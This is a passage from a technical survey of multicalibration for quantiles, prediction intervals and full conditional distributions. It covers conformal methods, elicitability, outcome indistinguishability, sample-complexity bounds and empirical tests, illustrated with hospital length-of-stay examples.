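for every group and every threshold. Among psychiatric patients with a margin of 6 days, for example, 90 percent of stays must fall within 6 days of the prediction. The guarantee is still an average over the patients in each slice. Foygel Barber and co-authors proved that a guarantee for every individual record is out of reach in general, even with data from a fixed population.

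### Tests on synthetic and census data

Jung and colleagues compared four methods with a target of 90 percent: BatchMVP, BatchGCP, split conformal prediction with one threshold for everybody, and the cautious method of Foygel Barber and co-authors. In their first experiment, they generated 40,000 cases with ten yes-or-no traits and 90 numerical ones. Each value of each yes-or-no trait defined a group, which made 20 overlapping groups. The outcome was a linear function of the traits plus random noise. Having a yes-or-no trait increased the noise, some traits much more than others. They used 5,000 cases to fit a linear regression, 15,000 to choose the thresholds and 20,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

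BatchGCP's coverage was nearly perfect in every group, while BatchMVP's was sometimes off by as much as one percentage point. The single threshold gave intervals that were too narrow for the groups with the noisiest outcomes and too wide for those with the least noise. The cautious method covered too many cases in nearly every group. BatchMVP needed about 46 patches on average. BatchGCP was about as well calibrated at each threshold as BatchMVP, although nothing in its design ensures this.

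The task in the second experiment was to predict people's incomes from 2018 census survey data in the ten largest American states. The groups were the two sexes and five of the nine race categories. In California, both new methods had nearly perfect coverage in all seven groups. The single threshold covered too few people in some groups and too many in others, while the cautious method covered far too many in some groups and generally gave much wider intervals. This time BatchMVP was better calibrated at each threshold than BatchGCP. It needed about 10 to 13 patches on average, depending on the state, and both new methods took a few seconds on tens of thousands of cases.

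These results show that the algorithm is fast and that its theoretical worst case predicts its behaviour poorly. They are less informative about small groups, because the researchers left out the four race categories with the least data and the definition allows larger errors in smaller groups. For anyone who only needs coverage within a few large groups, the much simpler BatchGCP did at least as well. BatchMVP is worth the extra work when people will act on the width of their own interval, since only BatchMVP guarantees that narrow and wide intervals are equally reliable.

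### Intervals for a changing population

Conformal prediction normally assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Gupta and colleagues consider a hospital at the start of a pandemic, where this assumption fails because the disease spreads to new populations and doctors learn to treat it better. In the worst case, an adversary chooses each patient's record and outcome, and the algorithm learns the outcome only after announcing an interval.

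For every group and every pair of endpoints, the algorithm tracks how far the number of covered outcomes is above or below the target. It combines these tallies into one penalty that grows exponentially with each tally's size, so a small penalty means every tally is small. If the algorithm knew the distribution of the adversary's next outcome, it could choose an interval that barely increased the penalty. As in the proof of Sandroni's theorem, the minimax theorem then implies that some random choice of interval barely increases the penalty whatever the adversary does. Here the algorithm can compute that choice in each round by solving a linear program. Tight intervals may not exist when outcomes concentrate on a single value, so some smoothness is again necessary.

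After $T$ rounds, the errors, measured as a fraction of all rounds, are of order $\sqrt{\log|C|/T}$. With 100 groups and a million rounds, this is about 0.002, ignoring constants. Coverage can therefore be off by about 2 percentage points on a slice that contains 10 percent of the rounds, and by about 20 points on a slice that contains 1 percent. If nobody belongs to more than $d$ groups, $\log d$ replaces $\log|C|$.

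Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that conformal prediction is simpler and handles many kinds of outcome, while their algorithm handles only numbers. Its average coverage is also never below the target when the population is stable, whereas the coverage of their method can be above or below the target. As with means, converting their algorithm into a predictor for a fixed population produces a randomized predictor. Jung and colleagues consider this generally impractical, so they developed BatchMVP.

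### Which summaries allow multicalibration

Besides means and quantiles, a hospital might want to predict the variance of a patient's length of stay, to measure how uncertain that length is. Even a perfect predictor of variance can fail the natural calibration condition, which is that among group members whose predicted variance is $v$, the outcomes have variance $v$.

Suppose two records are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. The true variance is then 0 for both records, and a perfect predictor of the variance outputs 0 for everybody. But half of the people who receive this prediction have the outcome 0 and half have the outcome 1, so the variance of their outcomes is ¼.

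Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, determined which summaries have this problem. A summary is elicitable if some loss function has it as the unique best prediction for every distribution. The squared loss elicits the mean and the pinball loss elicits a quantile. For continuous summaries that satisfy some mild technical conditions, they prove that these three statements are equivalent:

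1. The summary is elicitable.
2. If two distributions have the same value of the summary, every mixture of them has that value too.
3. A predictor that outputs the true value for every record is always calibrated.

The first statement implies the second because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so a prediction $v$ that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture. The second implies the third because the records to which a perfect predictor assigns $v$ all have the true value $v$, so by the second statement their mixture does too. Conversely, if two distributions with the same value have a mixture with a different value, the perfect predictor fails on some population with just two records, as the variance example shows. Noarov and Roth use a 2014 theorem by Ingo Steinwart and co-authors to show that the second statement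 implies the first.

Quantiles pass the test. If 90 percent of stays at each of two clinics last at most 8 days, then so do 90 percent of stays at the two clinics combined.

For any elicitable summary, the patching algorithm uses an identification function $V(v, y)$, whose average is zero exactly when $v$ is correct. This function is usually the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$, up to a constant factor. The algorithm finds slices where the average of $V$ is far from zero, and each patch lowers the loss. The proof requires the average of $V$ to increase with $v$, but not too fast. For quantiles, this average is the coverage error, so the limit on how fast it increases is the smoothness assumption again.

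| Summary | Identification function | Possible to multicalibrate? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $v - y$ | Yes |
| Quantile at level $\tau$ | $\mathbb{1}(y \leq v) - \tau$ | Yes |
| Expectile at level $\tau$ | $\lvert\tau - \mathbb{1}(y \leq v)\rvert\,(v - y)$ | Yes |
| Variance | None | Only together with the mean |
| Expected shortfall | None | Only together with a quantile |

An expectile weights outcomes above and below $v$ differently, as a quantile does, but it also takes their distance from $v$ into account, as a mean does. At level ½, the expectile is the mean.

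Expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, is an important measure of risk in finance. It cannot be multicalibrated by itself, because two groups can have the same expected shortfall while the combined group has a different one. Suppose two clinics have 100 patients each, and we take the average stay of the half who stay longest. At the first clinic everybody stays 6 days. At the second, 50 patients stay 1 day, 25 stay 2 days and 25 stay 10 days. The average is 6 days at both clinics. When we combine the clinics, the 100 patients who stay longest are the 25 who stay 10 days and 75 of those who stay 6, and their average is 7 days. Noarov and Roth show that most of a large family of risk measures used in finance cannot be multicalibrated by themselves. The exceptions are means, quantiles and two technical variants of quantiles.

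### Predicting the variance together with the mean

The variance fails because pooling people with different means creates extra variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]).$$

In the example with two records, the first term is 0 and the second is ¼. The second term is 0 if everyone in the pool has the same mean. Jung and colleagues (2020) therefore had the predictor output both a mean and a variance. Among group members who receive the mean $i$ and the variance $j$, the outcomes must have mean $i$ and variance $j$. This condition is called mean-conditioned moment multicalibration, and a perfect predictor always meets it. In the example, a perfect predictor outputs a mean of 0 for the first record and 1 for the second, so the two fall in different pools. The same approach works for higher moments, which are averages of higher powers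 of the difference from the mean.

Learning such a predictor involves a circular problem. Given a mean predictor $\mu(x)$, one can predict variances by applying the algorithm for means to the squared distance $(y - \mu(x))^2$. But the means must also be right within each group of people with the same variance prediction, and those groups can't be formed until the variances have been predicted. The algorithm therefore alternates between correcting the means and correcting the variances, and Jung and colleagues prove that it needs only a small number of rounds.

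The result can help find groups about whom the data contain little information. If the records are much less informative about one community, its members will receive higher predicted variances. The result can also be used to build prediction intervals. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 90 percent of any distribution lies within $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, standard deviations of its mean. Applying this to the predicted means and variances gives intervals with at least 90 percent coverage in every sufficiently large group, but they are often much too wide. For a normal distribution, 1.64 standard deviations would be enough, and 3.2 cover about 99.8 percent of outcomes. Quantile methods avoid this excess width because they target coverage directly.

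Noarov and Roth extend the alternating method to other pairs in which the second summary becomes elicitable once we know the first. For example, if the two clinics above had the same median, the longest-staying half of all their patients would be the longest-staying halves of each clinic put together. The average stay in that combined half would then be the average of the two clinics' figures, weighted by their numbers of patients. The extended method can therefore multicalibrate expected shortfall together with the matching quantile.

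### How much data quantiles need

Multicalibration needs about as much data for quantiles as for means. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the optimal rate for means, about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, also applies to expectiles under the same conditions. It applies to quantiles too if the outcomes also have a bounded density, the same smoothness assumption as before. For quantiles, $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute coverage error at each threshold within a group, multiplied by the group's share of the population.

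The lower bound uses the same staircase population as the proof for means, but each type of person now has a distribution of outcomes, and the quantiles of these distributions form the staircase. The proof needs distributions with two properties. First, a wrong threshold must cause a coverage error at least proportional to its distance from the right one, so a predictor with small errors has to follow the staircase. Second, distributions with nearby quantiles must be hard to tell apart, so following the staircase takes many samples. Such distributions exist for every quantile level.

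If we measure the error by squares, as in BatchMVP, the optimal number of samples grows as $\alpha^{-3/2}$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In BatchMVP's worst-case guarantee, the number grows as $\alpha^{-6}$, which is $10^{12}$ for the same $\alpha$. However, the optimal rate comes from a randomized predictor, while BatchMVP always gives identical records the same threshold.

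The upper bound relies on an online algorithm from *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). After $T$ rounds against an adversary, the algorithm's total squared error is of order $T^{1/3}$ for any elicitable summary with a sufficiently smooth identification function. Earlier algorithms for quantiles had a total squared error of order $T^{1/2}$ if they checked every group, or $T^{3/4}$ with a learning subroutine that searched for errors. Over a million rounds, these three totals correspond to average coverage errors of at most about 1, 3 and 18 percentage points respectively, ignoring constants. The new algorithm has the lowest error even when it uses such a subroutine.

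All these rates depend on smooth outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) proves that if an online algorithm chooses its predictions from a fixed finite set, then for some distribution of outcomes its average error does not shrink as it plays more rounds. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts only whole hours and every stay ends between 10:15 and 10:20 on the same morning. Each prediction then covers either all the stays or none of them, so its coverage misses a 90 percent target by at least 10 percentage points.

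## From quantiles to full conditional distributions

A hospital may want to know both the chance that a patient will stay longer than a week and the number of days within which 90 percent of similar patients will leave. A predicted distribution provides both. It gives each individual $x$ a function $F_x(t)$, the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $t$. The predicted quantile at level $\tau$ is the value of $t$ at which this function reaches $\tau$. Several standards exist for judging such predictions, and a predictor can meet the weakest while being wrong about every patient.

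### Where outcomes fall in their predicted distributions

The most common check replaces each outcome with its position in the predicted distribution,

$$Z = F_x(y),$$

known as the probability integral transform (PIT). If a patient had a predicted 80 percent chance of staying at most 7 days and stays exactly 7, then $Z = 0.8$. If the outcomes really came from the predicted distributions, $Z$ would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When a distribution gives a single value positive probability, $F_x$ jumps there, and $Z$ is a random number within the jump.

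Uniform PIT values ensure that, over the whole population, 90 percent of outcomes fall between the predicted 5 and 95 percent quantiles. But a predictor can get uniform PIT values by giving everybody the population's distribution, since $Z$ is then the outcome's rank among all outcomes. For example, if the two wards with a mean stay of 5 days are equally large, the population's distribution is 45 percent at 2 days, 50 percent at 5 and 5 percent at 32. Predicting this distribution for everybody makes the PIT values uniform overall, but on the ward where everybody stays for 5 days, they all lie between 0.45 and 0.95.

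An obvious remedy is to require uniform PIT values within every group, as *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) does for predictions of the time until an event. This condition is still weak. Suppose every patient's stay is equally likely to end at any time between day 10 and day 20. A predictor tosses a coin for each patient and predicts a uniform distribution over either 10 to 30 days or 0 to 20 days. The PIT values lie between 0 and ½ for patients with the longer prediction and between ½ and 1 for the others, so they are uniform in every group. Yet the longer prediction has a median of 20 days, which none of its patients exceed, and the shorter one has a median of 10 days, which all of its patients exceed.

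A popular recalibration method, described in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026), has the same limitation. It estimates $T(u) = \Pr[Z \leq u]$ from past cases and replaces each $F_x$ with $T(F_x)$, which makes the new PIT values uniform by construction. But $T$ is the same for everyone, and in the coin-toss example it changes nothing. Wessel and Allen add that the method can hide errors about the outcomes that matter most, such as negative electricity prices.

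### Calibration given the whole prediction

The strongest standard looks separately at the people who receive each predicted distribution. For every group $S$ in $C$, every predicted distribution $F$ and every $t$, it requires

$$\Pr[\,y \leq t \mid F_x = F,\ x \in S\,] = F(t).$$

*Distribution Calibration for Regression* (Song, Diethe and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version without groups as distribution calibration, which statisticians call auto-calibration. For a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability describes the whole distribution, so the version with groups is ordinary multicalibration.

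The coin-toss predictor fails because nobody who receives the longer prediction stays beyond day 20. Predicting the population's distribution for everyone passes if the only group is the whole population, just as a constant probability can be perfectly calibrated, but it fails once $C$ contains the two wards.

Distribution calibration within groups implies quantile multicalibration at every level. Among group members with the same predicted distribution, a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes fall at or below that distribution's $\tau$-quantile. Pooling members whose predicted distributions differ but have the same $\tau$-quantile leaves this fraction unchanged.

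Checking the condition directly is hard because nearly every patient may receive a different distribution. Even if three numbers describe each distribution and each number takes only 20 values, there are 8,000 possible predictions, so 100,000 patients provide an average of 12.5 cases per prediction. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe the check as very difficult, if not impossible, for real-valued outcomes. Song and colleagues' correction method uses outcomes from people with similar predictions. Wessel and Allen point out that such methods typically need fairly strong modelling assumptions and have no finite-sample guarantee.

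### A grid of quantile levels

A more practical approach is to train a separate quantile predictor $f_\tau$ for each of the levels 5, 10, 15, …, 95 percent. *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) mentions the standard version, which fits several quantiles with the pinball loss and combines them into a distribution. Making each predictor quantile multicalibrated adds a guarantee for each group.

The guarantee extends to intervals. In any group, 95 percent of outcomes fall at or below the upper endpoint $f_{0.95}(x)$ and 5 percent at or below the lower endpoint $f_{0.05}(x)$. If the endpoints are in the right order,

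$$\Pr[\,f_{0.05}(x) < y \leq f_{0.95}(x) \mid x \in S\,] = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90.$$

With approximate multicalibration, the errors at the two ends can add up. For a group that makes up 4 percent of the population, BatchMVP's condition with $\alpha = 0.0001$ permits an error of up to 5 percentage points at each end, so the interval's coverage could be from 80 to 100 percent.

Even exact quantile multicalibration doesn't ensure that 90 percent of outcomes fall inside the interval among patients who receive the same two endpoints. Suppose four intervals are equally common, and every group contains the same mixture of them:

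| Predicted interval | Stays below it | Stays inside it | Stays above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 20 days | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 to 10 days | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 to 20 days | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Among patients given the same lower endpoint, 5 percent have stays below it, and among patients given the same upper endpoint, 5 percent have stays above it. Both quantile predictors are therefore perfectly multicalibrated. But a patient given an interval of 2 to 10 days has a 20 percent chance of a stay outside it. The online algorithm of Gupta and colleagues avoids this problem by tracking coverage for every pair of endpoints.

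A predictor can be calibrated at every quantile level, not just those on a grid, without being calibrated as a whole distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, constructed such a predictor that is also calibrated at every threshold. It uses two predicted distributions that coincide up to some point. For example, suppose half the patients receive one distribution and half receive another, and both distributions put 25 percent of stays in the first day and 25 percent in the second, spread evenly within each day. The real shares are 35 and 15 percent for the first group of patients, and 15 and 35 percent for the second. The two distributions have the same quantiles below the median, so any check of those quantiles pools all the patients, and the errors cancel. If the distributions differ for longer stays but are both correct there, the predictor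 passes the calibration check at every quantile level and every threshold.

### When quantiles cross

Separate training can also give a patient a predicted median above their 90 percent quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Sorting each patient's quantiles into increasing order fixes this, and it always lowers the total pinball loss. If the predictions at levels $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ are $b$ and $a$, with $a < b$, swapping them reduces the sum of the two losses by exactly

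$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(b - a),$$

whatever the outcome.

However, sorting can destroy calibration. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are in a long-stay ward, where everyone stays more than 12 days and half stay at most 30. Of the other 950 patients, 475 stay at most 4 days and 900 at most 12. The median predictor outputs 30 days for the long-stay ward and 4 days for everyone else, while the 90 percent predictor outputs 12 days for everyone. Both are calibrated over the whole population, but their predictions cross for the long-stay patients. Sorting swaps the two predictions for these patients. The 90 percent predictions then cover 92.5 percent of all patients, but only half of the long-stay ward, and the median predictions cover 47.5 percent of all patients.

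The crossing shows that $C$ is missing a group. Among the people whose predicted median is above their predicted 90 percent quantile, the median covers at least as many outcomes as the 90 percent quantile, so it can't cover 50 percent of them while the other covers 90 percent. If $C$ contained this group, multicalibration would rule out the crossing.

An algorithm can also alternate between sorting and patching. Sorting never raises the total pinball loss, so the limit on the number of patches still holds, and the process ends with quantiles that are both sorted and approximately multicalibrated.

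### One score for the whole distribution

The pinball losses at all levels add up to a well-known measure of the quality of a predicted distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau), y\big)\,d\tau = \int \big(F(t) - \mathbb{1}(y \leq t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

A lower score is better. If stays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days, predicting that distribution gives an average score of 1.67 days, while predicting exactly 5 days for everyone gives 2.5 days. The true distribution always has the lowest expected score.

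Twice the average pinball loss over the 19 levels of the grid approximates the CRPS, so each quantile patch lowers this approximation. But a low average score doesn't guarantee calibration, since a large error in a small group barely changes the average. Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* that models trained on the CRPS often predict narrower distributions than models fitted by maximum likelihood.

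### Calibrating the probability at each threshold

The second formula for the CRPS adds up the squared losses for the events "$y$ is at most $t$". Each of these is a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability $F_x(t)$, so the original multicalibration algorithm can make the probabilities accurate in every group:

$$\Pr[\,y \leq t \mid F_x(t) = v,\ x \in S\,] = v.$$

Repeating this for a grid of thresholds produces an approximate distribution. As with quantiles, the probabilities may come out in the wrong order. Sorting them never raises the total squared loss, but the algorithm must then recheck calibration. Unlike the quantile method, this one doesn't require smooth outcomes, so hospitals can record stays in whole days.

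Gneiting and Resin prove that calibration at every threshold is equivalent to calibration at every quantile level if the predictor uses a countable set of distributions that are continuous and strictly increasing on the same interval. The equivalence can fail for whole days. An example from Resin and colleagues, restated here for hospital stays, uses three predicted distributions:

| Share of patients | Predicted chance of 1, 2 or 3 days | Actual share staying 1, 2 or 3 days |
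|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 20% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 20%, 70% |
| 20% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The predicted probabilities of staying at most 1 day and at most 2 days are both calibrated. For instance, 40 percent of patients have a predicted 25 percent chance of staying at most 1 day, and 25 percent of those patients do. But the predicted medians are 1, 2 and 2 days, and only 46 percent of patients stay no longer than their predicted median.

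The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the decision. A hospital that transfers patients after a week needs the probability of a stay longer than 7 days, while one that reserves beds needs a quantile of the length of stay. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a stronger form of threshold calibration that requires uniform PIT values among people selected by their predicted probability at a threshold. This form is still weaker than distribution calibration.

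### Indistinguishability beyond yes-or-no outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) can be used to judge a whole distribution without checking its quantiles or thresholds one by one. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a model $M$ that gives each person a distribution $M(x)$ over possible outcomes. Each test in a chosen class takes the record, the predicted distribution and an outcome as input. The model satisfies generative OI if no test in the class can tell real outcomes from ones drawn from $M(x)$ with an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

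Dwork and colleagues learn such models with a generalisation of the multiplicative weights algorithm. In the basic form of the algorithm, when a test accepts real outcomes more often by $\Delta$, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every outcome that the test accepts by $e^{4\Delta}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distributions and the model, a standard measure of their difference, by at least $2\Delta^2$. If the model starts with equal probabilities for $\ell$ outcomes, the divergence is at most $\ln \ell$, so the number of updates is at most

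$$\frac{\ln \ell}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, increasing the number of outcomes from 2 to 365 raises this limit only from 34 to 294.

One can simplify the model by assuming that every distribution has a particular form, such as normal, and predicting only its parameters. But then it may be impossible to pass the tests. A normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation of 5 days gives a 16 percent chance of a negative length of stay, an error that a test can easily detect. A narrower distribution would reduce that chance but predict too few long stays.

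A predictor can also give only some statistics, such as the mean and variance, instead of a full distribution. Dwork and colleagues call the predictions existentially OI if some model with those statistics passes all the tests. A weaker version, oblivious OI, restricts the tests to those whose chance of accepting depends on the outcome's distribution only through the predicted statistics. For statistics that behave like averages once others are fixed, as the variance does once the mean is fixed, oblivious OI is equivalent to a form of multicalibration.

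Generative OI guarantees only what its tests can detect. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* instead allows every possible test that sees the group membership $c(x)$, the outcome and the predicted distribution, but nothing else about the person. The predictor is multicalibrated with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every $c$ in $C$,

$$(c(x), \tilde{y}, p(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad (c(x), y, p(x))$$

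are within statistical distance $\varepsilon$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the simulated outcome and $p(x)$ is now a whole distribution. The statistical distance is the largest difference in acceptance rates that any test can achieve. When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is exactly distribution calibration within each group.

The guarantee works for any finite set of outcomes but requires a lot of data. For $\ell$ outcomes, the paper gives a bound of about $\log|C| + (1/\varepsilon)^\ell$ samples, ignoring factors polynomial in $\ell/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term is $10^{10}$ for ten outcomes and $10^{30}$ for 30 possible lengths of stay. The best earlier bound was $\log|C| \times (\ell/\varepsilon)^{4\ell}$, which is $10^{80} \times \log|C|$ for ten outcomes.

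Low-degree multicalibration, which checks the errors using only polynomial weights, is far cheaper. The same paper gives a bound of order

$$\frac{\big(\log|C| + k\log(\ell/\varepsilon)\big)\log \ell}{\varepsilon^4}$$

for degree $k$. For 30 lengths of stay, 22,000 groups, $k = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 700,000 samples, ignoring constants.

### Predicting only what the losses need

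Many decisions don't require a whole distribution. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, imagine a retailer who sells an item for \$1 and buys it at a wholesale price $c$ that changes from day to day. If the retailer stocks an amount $t$ and demand is $y$, the loss is

$$\ell_c(y, t) = ct - \min(t, y).$$

If a retailer has stocked $t$ units, stocking slightly more costs $c$ per unit and brings in \$1 per unit if demand exceeds $t$. The best stock is therefore the quantile of demand at level $1 - c$. At a wholesale price of 20 cents, the retailer should stock enough to meet demand 80 percent of the time. Since the price can vary, the forecast must cover every quantile.

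Gopalan and colleagues call a set of statistics sufficient for a family of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the family. Each statistic is the average of some function of the outcome. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the losses have limited steepness, it is enough to know the probability that the outcome falls in each interval of width $\varepsilon$. This takes about $1/\varepsilon$ statistics, and in general fewer are not enough. If the losses are also convex in the outcome, as the retailer's are, about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ statistics suffice. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this reduces the number from 1,000 to 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

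Fewer statistics are enough here because convex functions have a simple structure. We divide the range of outcomes into $m = 1/\varepsilon$ steps. Apart from a constant and a linear term, every convex function on this grid is a weighted sum of hinge functions, which are zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. The limit on steepness keeps the sum of the weights small. Of the $m$ possible hinges, we keep only one in every $m^{1/3}$, or about $m^{2/3}$ in total. Any other hinge differs from the nearest one kept by a sum of at most $m^{1/3}$ interval functions. A further $m^{2/3}$ statistics, up to logarithmic factors, approximate each interval function closely enough to keep the total error within about one step.

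A predictor of these statistics is an omnipredictor if it is calibrated and also multiaccurate on functions derived from the losses and the benchmark rules. The proof again compares real and simulated outcomes, but the predicted statistics may not match any possible distribution. For example, a mean of 5 and a mean square of 20 would imply a negative variance. Gopalan and colleagues therefore simulate a person's outcome by drawing a real outcome from the people who receive the same predictions. Calibration ensures that the statistics of these outcomes are close to the predicted ones.

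The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of statistics, because calibration must hold for each combination of predicted values, so it is impractical for 100 statistics. It is more useful for smaller families of losses. For example, the mean and the mean square are enough for the squared loss.

### The price of joint calibration

Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* how quickly the amount of data must grow when several predictions have to be calibrated together. They study a sequence of $k$ summaries, each identifiable once the previous ones are known. Their main example is the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a hospital stay. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and pooling patients with different means can create it artificially. If 90 percent of patients always stay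 for 3 days and the other 10 percent always stay for 13, neither set has any skewness, but the pooled stays have a long right tail. Skewness predictions must therefore be right among people who share the same predicted mean and variance.

Lu and colleagues measure the error separately for each complete list of $k$ predictions and add up the absolute values. For every fixed $k \geq 2$, and under some regularity conditions, they prove that a randomized predictor needs at most about

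$$\varepsilon^{-(k+2)} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log|C|$$

samples. In the worst case it also needs at least $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the number of groups is only polylogarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$.

The exponent comes from balancing rounding error against random error, as for a single mean. With about $1/\varepsilon$ values for each of the $k$ predictions, there are about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ possible lists, so about $n\varepsilon^k$ people receive each list. The random error is then about $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon^k}$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when $n = \varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$. Setting $k = 1$ recovers the rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*.

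| Predictions calibrated together | Samples | For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $10^6$ |
| Quantile and expected shortfall | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Mean, variance and skewness | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $10^{10}$ |

A grid of quantiles also fits the definition because each quantile is identifiable on its own, though Lu and colleagues do not work out this case. If their regularity conditions hold, calibrating 19 quantiles together would take about $\varepsilon^{-21}$ samples, or $10^{21}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Calibrating each one separately takes about 1,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the same samples work for all 19 levels.

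### Proofs and grid approximations

The available guarantees for distributions differ in what they prove and what they leave open:

| Method | Proved for every group in $C$, up to a stated error | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate quantiles | Coverage at each predicted threshold, for levels on the grid | Levels between grid points, and coverage given several quantiles |
| Separate thresholds | Outcome rates at each predicted probability, for thresholds on the grid | Thresholds between grid points, and calibration given the whole distribution |
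| Generative OI | The acceptance rate of every test in the class | Errors that only other tests can detect |
| Statistical-distance multicalibration | Distribution calibration for finitely many outcomes | Differences within a cell, if continuous outcomes are rounded to cells |
| $k$ linked summaries | Joint calibration of those $k$ numbers | The rest of the distribution |

Omniprediction for regression is missing from the table because its guarantee concerns losses, not accuracy within groups.

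For continuous outcomes, no practical method guarantees distribution calibration within groups. If the outcomes are rounded to 20 cells, the statistical-distance bound with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives a sample size of about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$.

A quantile grid gives a much weaker guarantee but is feasible. With 19 sorted and perfectly multicalibrated quantiles, each of the 20 ranges between and beyond them contains 5 percent of every group's outcomes on average. If we join the quantiles into a continuous distribution, the share of a group's PIT values below any threshold is therefore within 5 percentage points of the correct share.

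The grid also doesn't show how far outcomes extend beyond the last quantile. The longest 5 percent of stays could end a day after the 95 percent threshold or a year after it. Adding a 99 percent level reduces the undescribed tail to 1 percent of stays, but a group with 1 percent of 100,000 patients has only about ten stays above that threshold, and chance typically shifts that count by about three.

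## Results on real data and in deployed systems

Patching can make any predictor multicalibrated, but a hospital or a bank can't learn from that how badly its current model fails. If ordinary training already removes most errors within groups, a separate correction step may add little except mistakes caused by noise. Researchers have tested whether the extra step helps, using surveys, loan records, images, patient data and the models behind Meta's products, and their conclusions differ.

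### Forty thousand runs

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They trained ten types of model, from decision trees to neural networks with 90 million weights. Five of their nine data sets were tables, two were text and two were images, and every task was a yes-or-no prediction. For each data set they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each with at least 0.5 percent of the data.

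They then applied two kinds of multicalibration algorithm, the original patching algorithm and the game-based methods of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, with many settings. This took more than 40,000 runs on the tables and 1,700 on the text and images. They also tried standard calibration methods that ignore the groups, such as isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function that converts old predictions into new ones.

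Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that averages over nearby predictions instead of sorting them into bins. The following results are for about 11,000 records from an American health survey, where the task was to predict whether a household makes at least ten medical visits:

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Patching | Game-based |
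|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The first three models were well calibrated over the whole population, and neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved their worst group. The other three were poorly calibrated, and patching greatly reduced their errors. But patching led to the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 percent, whatever the starting model, probably because the best setting reserved all the training data for patching and left none for training the model. Always answering "no" would be right for about 83.1 percent of these households, while the unpatched neural network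 was right for 86.4 percent.

On three of the other tables, the gains for well-calibrated models were at most 0.01. The exception was a set of Texas mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network's worst-group error there was lowest when patching received 40 percent of the training data, but its accuracy was then about 2 percent lower than when patching received 10 percent, the most accurate setting. Using the same data for training and patching avoids this tradeoff, but on a set of credit card records it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

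Multicalibration helped more with text and images than with tabular data. Patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that looks for tumours in images of lymph nodes, and from 0.09 to 0.05 for one that classifies Amazon reviews. For a network that detects toxic comments, patching reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Three of the four text and image datasets were much larger than the tabular datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

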